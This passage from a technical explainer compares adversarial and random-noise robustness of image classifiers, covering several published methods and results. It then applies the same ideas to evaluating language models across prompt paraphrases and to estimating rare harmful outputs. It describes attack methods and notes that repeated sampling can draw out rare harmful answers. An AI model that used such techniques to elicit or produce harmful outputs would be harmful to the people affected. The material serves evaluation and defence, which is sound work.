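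Part of the disagreement may come from how one treats images that a network misclassifies even without noise. In Robey and colleagues' results, the share of images that pass the 99% test, divided by clean accuracy, is 97.6% for adversarial training, 94.4% for their own method and 83.9% for ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore protects a larger share of the images it classifies correctly, but it classifies fewer images correctly without noise.

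In a more recent method, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, 2026) sample adversarial examples at random and reduce the influence of those with very high losses by weighting each example in proportion to e^(−cℓ), where ℓ is its loss and c is a constant. They report consistent gains in accuracy under random perturbations.

Their theoretical argument is a lower bound on the share of harmless perturbations, written in terms of the divergence between two distributions. The terms largely cancel, leaving

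share of harmless perturbations ≥ 1 − 𝔼[ℓ]/ℓ_min,

where 𝔼[ℓ] is the average loss under random noise and ℓ_min is the lowest loss at any misclassified point. This is Markov's inequality again. For the usual cross-entropy loss, ℓ_min is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half whenever the network errs. An average loss of 0.007 under noise therefore guarantees that about 99% of perturbations are harmless. It also follows that the ideal objective is the same as that of training on noise. The weights exactly undo the preference for harmful examples, although in practice a small batch of samples only approximates them.

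### Estimating small error rates

According to *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023), adversarial robustness depends only on whether an input's error rate under noise is above zero, not on how high it is. Inputs with error rates of 30% and 10⁻¹⁹⁰ both fail the adversarial test, but only the first is likely to cause an accident.

An error rate for a whole network is easy to estimate. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) define the statistically robust risk as the loss averaged over both inputs and random perturbations. They find that one noisy copy per image is often enough for both training and evaluation, because errors in the estimates for each image cancel in the average. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points.

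They illustrate this measure's purpose with medical scans that contain random noise. One network resists every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under noise on the rest. Another is fully robust on far fewer scans but is correct under 95% of random perturbations overall. The first has the better adversarial score, but the second may lead to fewer misdiagnoses.

However, the overall error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread over inputs, which matters when a network sees the same object repeatedly. Suppose a camera takes 100 independently noisy pictures of each object and the overall error rate is 1%. The network will make at least one mistake on 63% of objects if all are equally at risk, but on only 1% if some objects always fail and the rest never do.

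Estimating the error rate of a single robust input is much harder. If the rate is one in a billion, ordinary sampling needs about 100 billion draws to find 100 errors. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a very unlikely event by breaking it into a series of more likely ones.

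The method needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to an error, such as the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which reaches zero at the boundary. One might start with 1,000 random perturbations, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and replace the rest with copies of those. Small random moves then spread the copies out without letting any score fall below the lowest of the 100. Each round reaches perturbations about ten times as rare as the last. If a tenth of the samples cross the boundary in the ninth round, the estimated error rate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This estimate requires thousands of samples and their moves instead of billions of draws.

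On benchmark problems, Webb and colleagues' method could match the results of formal verification, and it scaled to larger networks. Any error it finds proves that the network isn't robust, but if it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate. Splitting works best when scores rise gradually towards the errors. It can miss a small region of errors if the surrounding points have ordinary scores, just as a gradient attack can fail where the gradient gives no direction.

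### Noise biased towards an attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, approaches the gap from the other end. He starts with a successful attack and measures how much randomness it can tolerate. If v is the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, he draws

ξ = κv + z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise in all D input dimensions, and rescales ξ to the size of the attack. At κ = 0 the perturbation is ordinary random noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. The directional perturbation risk at a given κ is the share of such perturbations that the network misclassifies. Rossolini estimates it from 256 samples per image.

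The noise z has length about √D, so the cosine of the angle between ξ and v is about κ/√(D + κ²). The perturbation clearly points towards the attack once κ is comparable to √D, which is 388 for ImageNet and 55 for CIFAR-10. Rossolini chooses a more conservative reference value, κ* = D^(1/4), which is about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10.

Rossolini tested several standard attacks and one of his own, which averages gradients over noisy copies to find wider regions of errors. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, both under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. It shows his attack with the standard setting on ImageNet and with one of the four settings he tried on CIFAR-10.

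| Attack | ImageNet: success | κ for 25% errors | Errors at κ* | CIFAR-10: success | κ for 25% errors | Errors at κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossolini's attack | 99.0% | 41 | 10.6% | 86% | 21 | 6.7% |
| Single gradient step | 92.9% | 52 | 9.4% | 65.6% | 31 | 5.7% |
| Several steps with momentum | 99.9% | 54 | 7.9% | 98% | 23 | 5.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 5 steps | 99.9% | 153 | 2.6% | 99.4% | 52 | 2.2% |
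| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 244 | 1.5% | 99.9% | 61 | 1.8% |

Projected gradient descent succeeds on practically every image, but only when the perturbation follows its direction closely. After 20 steps, a 25% error rate requires an angle to the attack direction of about 58° on ImageNet and 42° on CIFAR-10. A single gradient step succeeds less often but finds directions that tolerate much more noise. A vision transformer on ImageNet showed a similar pattern, with 20 steps of projected gradient descent requiring κ = 379 and a single step requiring κ = 114.

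Part of the difference between settings comes from the size of the perturbation. Suppose the boundary is flat and perpendicular to v, and the attack is m times as long as the distance to it. Half of the biased perturbations then cross the boundary when κ = √D/√(m² − 1). On ImageNet, this is about 39 for an attack ten times as long as necessary and 224 for one twice as long. A larger perturbation limit should therefore lower the required κ. When Rossolini doubled the limit to 8/255, the required κ for ResNet-50 fell from 41 to 26 for his own attack and from 244 to 165 for 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

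Rossolini also tried up to 700,000 uniformly random perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. This random search still fooled the networks on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large perturbation sizes. The half-space model predicts this gap, because finding one error in 700,000 draws typically requires noise about 12 times as long as the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10 and about 83 times on ImageNet.

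### What attack success shows about accidents

Perturbations at κ* resemble random noise only in their angle to the attack direction, although Rossolini describes κ* as a regime that remains statistically close to random noise. On ImageNet, this angle is about 87°, which is nearly perpendicular, but ordinary noise is typically within about 0.15° of perpendicular. In units of κ, the component of ordinary noise along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a component of κ* or more is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁸⁶ on ImageNet.

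The 10.6% of errors at κ* is therefore not an estimate of how often random noise would fool the network. Rossolini's own check supports this, since the risk at κ = 2 correlated strongly across images with the risk under unbiased noise, but the correlation weakened sharply as κ increased. He presents κ* as a convenient reference point and bases his conclusions on the overall trend at low κ, which doesn't depend on the exact value of κ*.

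His main conclusion, that the success rate of an attack at a fixed size limit is a poor estimate of accident risk, holds and is strengthened by this calculation. If two CIFAR-10 images have flat boundaries at distances of 0.05 and 0.45, an attack with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 succeeds on both. Under random noise of length 1, however, the error rate is about 0.3% for the first image and about 10⁻¹³⁷ for the second. The distance to the nearest error does distinguish the two images.

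A network's confidence may help identify the inputs at risk. At κ = 5, the high-risk images were mostly those on which the network had low confidence even without noise. Large numbers of high-confidence images became high-risk only at κ of about 50 or more. For the vision transformer at κ = 20, no image with confidence above 0.8 had a risk of 0.5 or more. This result suggests that confidence is useful for predicting errors under noise, even though it is unreliable against deliberate attacks.

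An attack can still give useful information about safety. If a proof rules out every error within a ball around an input, no random perturbation inside that ball can cause an error. But accidental changes to real images rarely resemble independent noise in every pixel. Fog, motion blur and a dirty lens change many pixels together, so even an exact error rate under Gaussian noise may differ from the error rate under these conditions.

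### Prompts instead of pixels

The same problem arises for language models, but with no agreed perturbation ball. The smallest change to a prompt replaces one token (a word or part of a word). This can reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", while a complete rewording may preserve it. Evaluators therefore have to choose a set of prompts that should get the same answer. The prompts may be paraphrases, or they may differ only in format, such as punctuation or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

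If the set is small, one can test every prompt in it and find the worst result exactly. But "worst" can mean the lowest score of any single format over the whole test, or the worst result for each question separately. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in ten formats and is right 90% of the time overall:

| Pattern of errors | Lowest score of any format | Questions right in all ten formats |
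|---|---|---|
| Errors fall at random | about 88.5% | about 35% |
| The same 100 questions fail in every format | 90% | 90% |
| One format fails on every question | 0% | 0% |

When errors fall at random, the model scores almost the same in all ten formats. Comparing those scores would suggest that the model is stable, even though it gets about two thirds of the questions wrong in at least one format.

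The worst result also depends on the number of paraphrases tested. If errors are random, increasing that number from ten to 100 reduces the share of questions that the model always gets right from 35% to about 0.003%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable between models only if the prompts are the same. Counting the questions for which the model answers at least 90% of the paraphrases correctly makes the score less dependent on the number tested. This is Robey and colleagues' measure with ρ = 0.1.

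Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model fails on one of ten paraphrases, the wording may not be the cause. A fair comparison also requires running the original prompt ten times and checking whether the model fails more often on the paraphrases.

A test may miss rare harmful outputs because it contains thousands of prompts, while the deployed model receives millions. Evaluators can estimate each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output and extrapolate from the prompts with the highest probabilities. Suppose that among 10,000 prompts, 100 have a probability above one in a million, ten above one in 100,000 and one above one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the threshold reduces the number of prompts above it tenfold. If this pattern continues, ten million prompts from the same source will include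 about one with a probability above 10%.

Such small probabilities are difficult to estimate. The probability of one exact piece of text is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token. But a harmful answer can take many forms, so its total probability usually has to be estimated by repeated sampling, which takes millions of runs per prompt at these rates. The extrapolation also assumes that the tail keeps its shape and that future prompts come from the same source. People who deliberately search for harmful outputs violate the second assumption, even if the estimate is accurate for ordinary users.

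### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on how the damaging inputs will arise:

| Source of the risk | Suitable measure | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Error rate under a realistic distribution of disturbances | Disturbances missing from that distribution |
| Repeated use at scale | Rare-event estimate, or extrapolation from the tail | Isolated pockets of errors, and changes in the tail beyond the sample |
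| A capable adversary | Strong attack, or a proof that no error exists | How likely an error is by chance, and changes outside the permitted set |

The more often a network is used, the lower the tolerated error rate has to be to keep the total number of errors small. A tolerance of ρ = 0.01 allows, on average, 10,000 errors in a million uses. Keeping the expected number below one requires an error rate below one in a million, and confirming that rate by ordinary sampling with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without an error.

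The q-norm combines the probability of a loss with its size, so it doesn't directly answer any of these questions. It is more useful for comparing networks, since it can show that one is better on typical perturbations and another on rare ones.

The boundary between accidental and deliberate failure also depends on how many attempts a person can make. If a language model gives a harmful answer to some request 0.1% of the time, someone who repeats the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, even with no skill at designing attacks.
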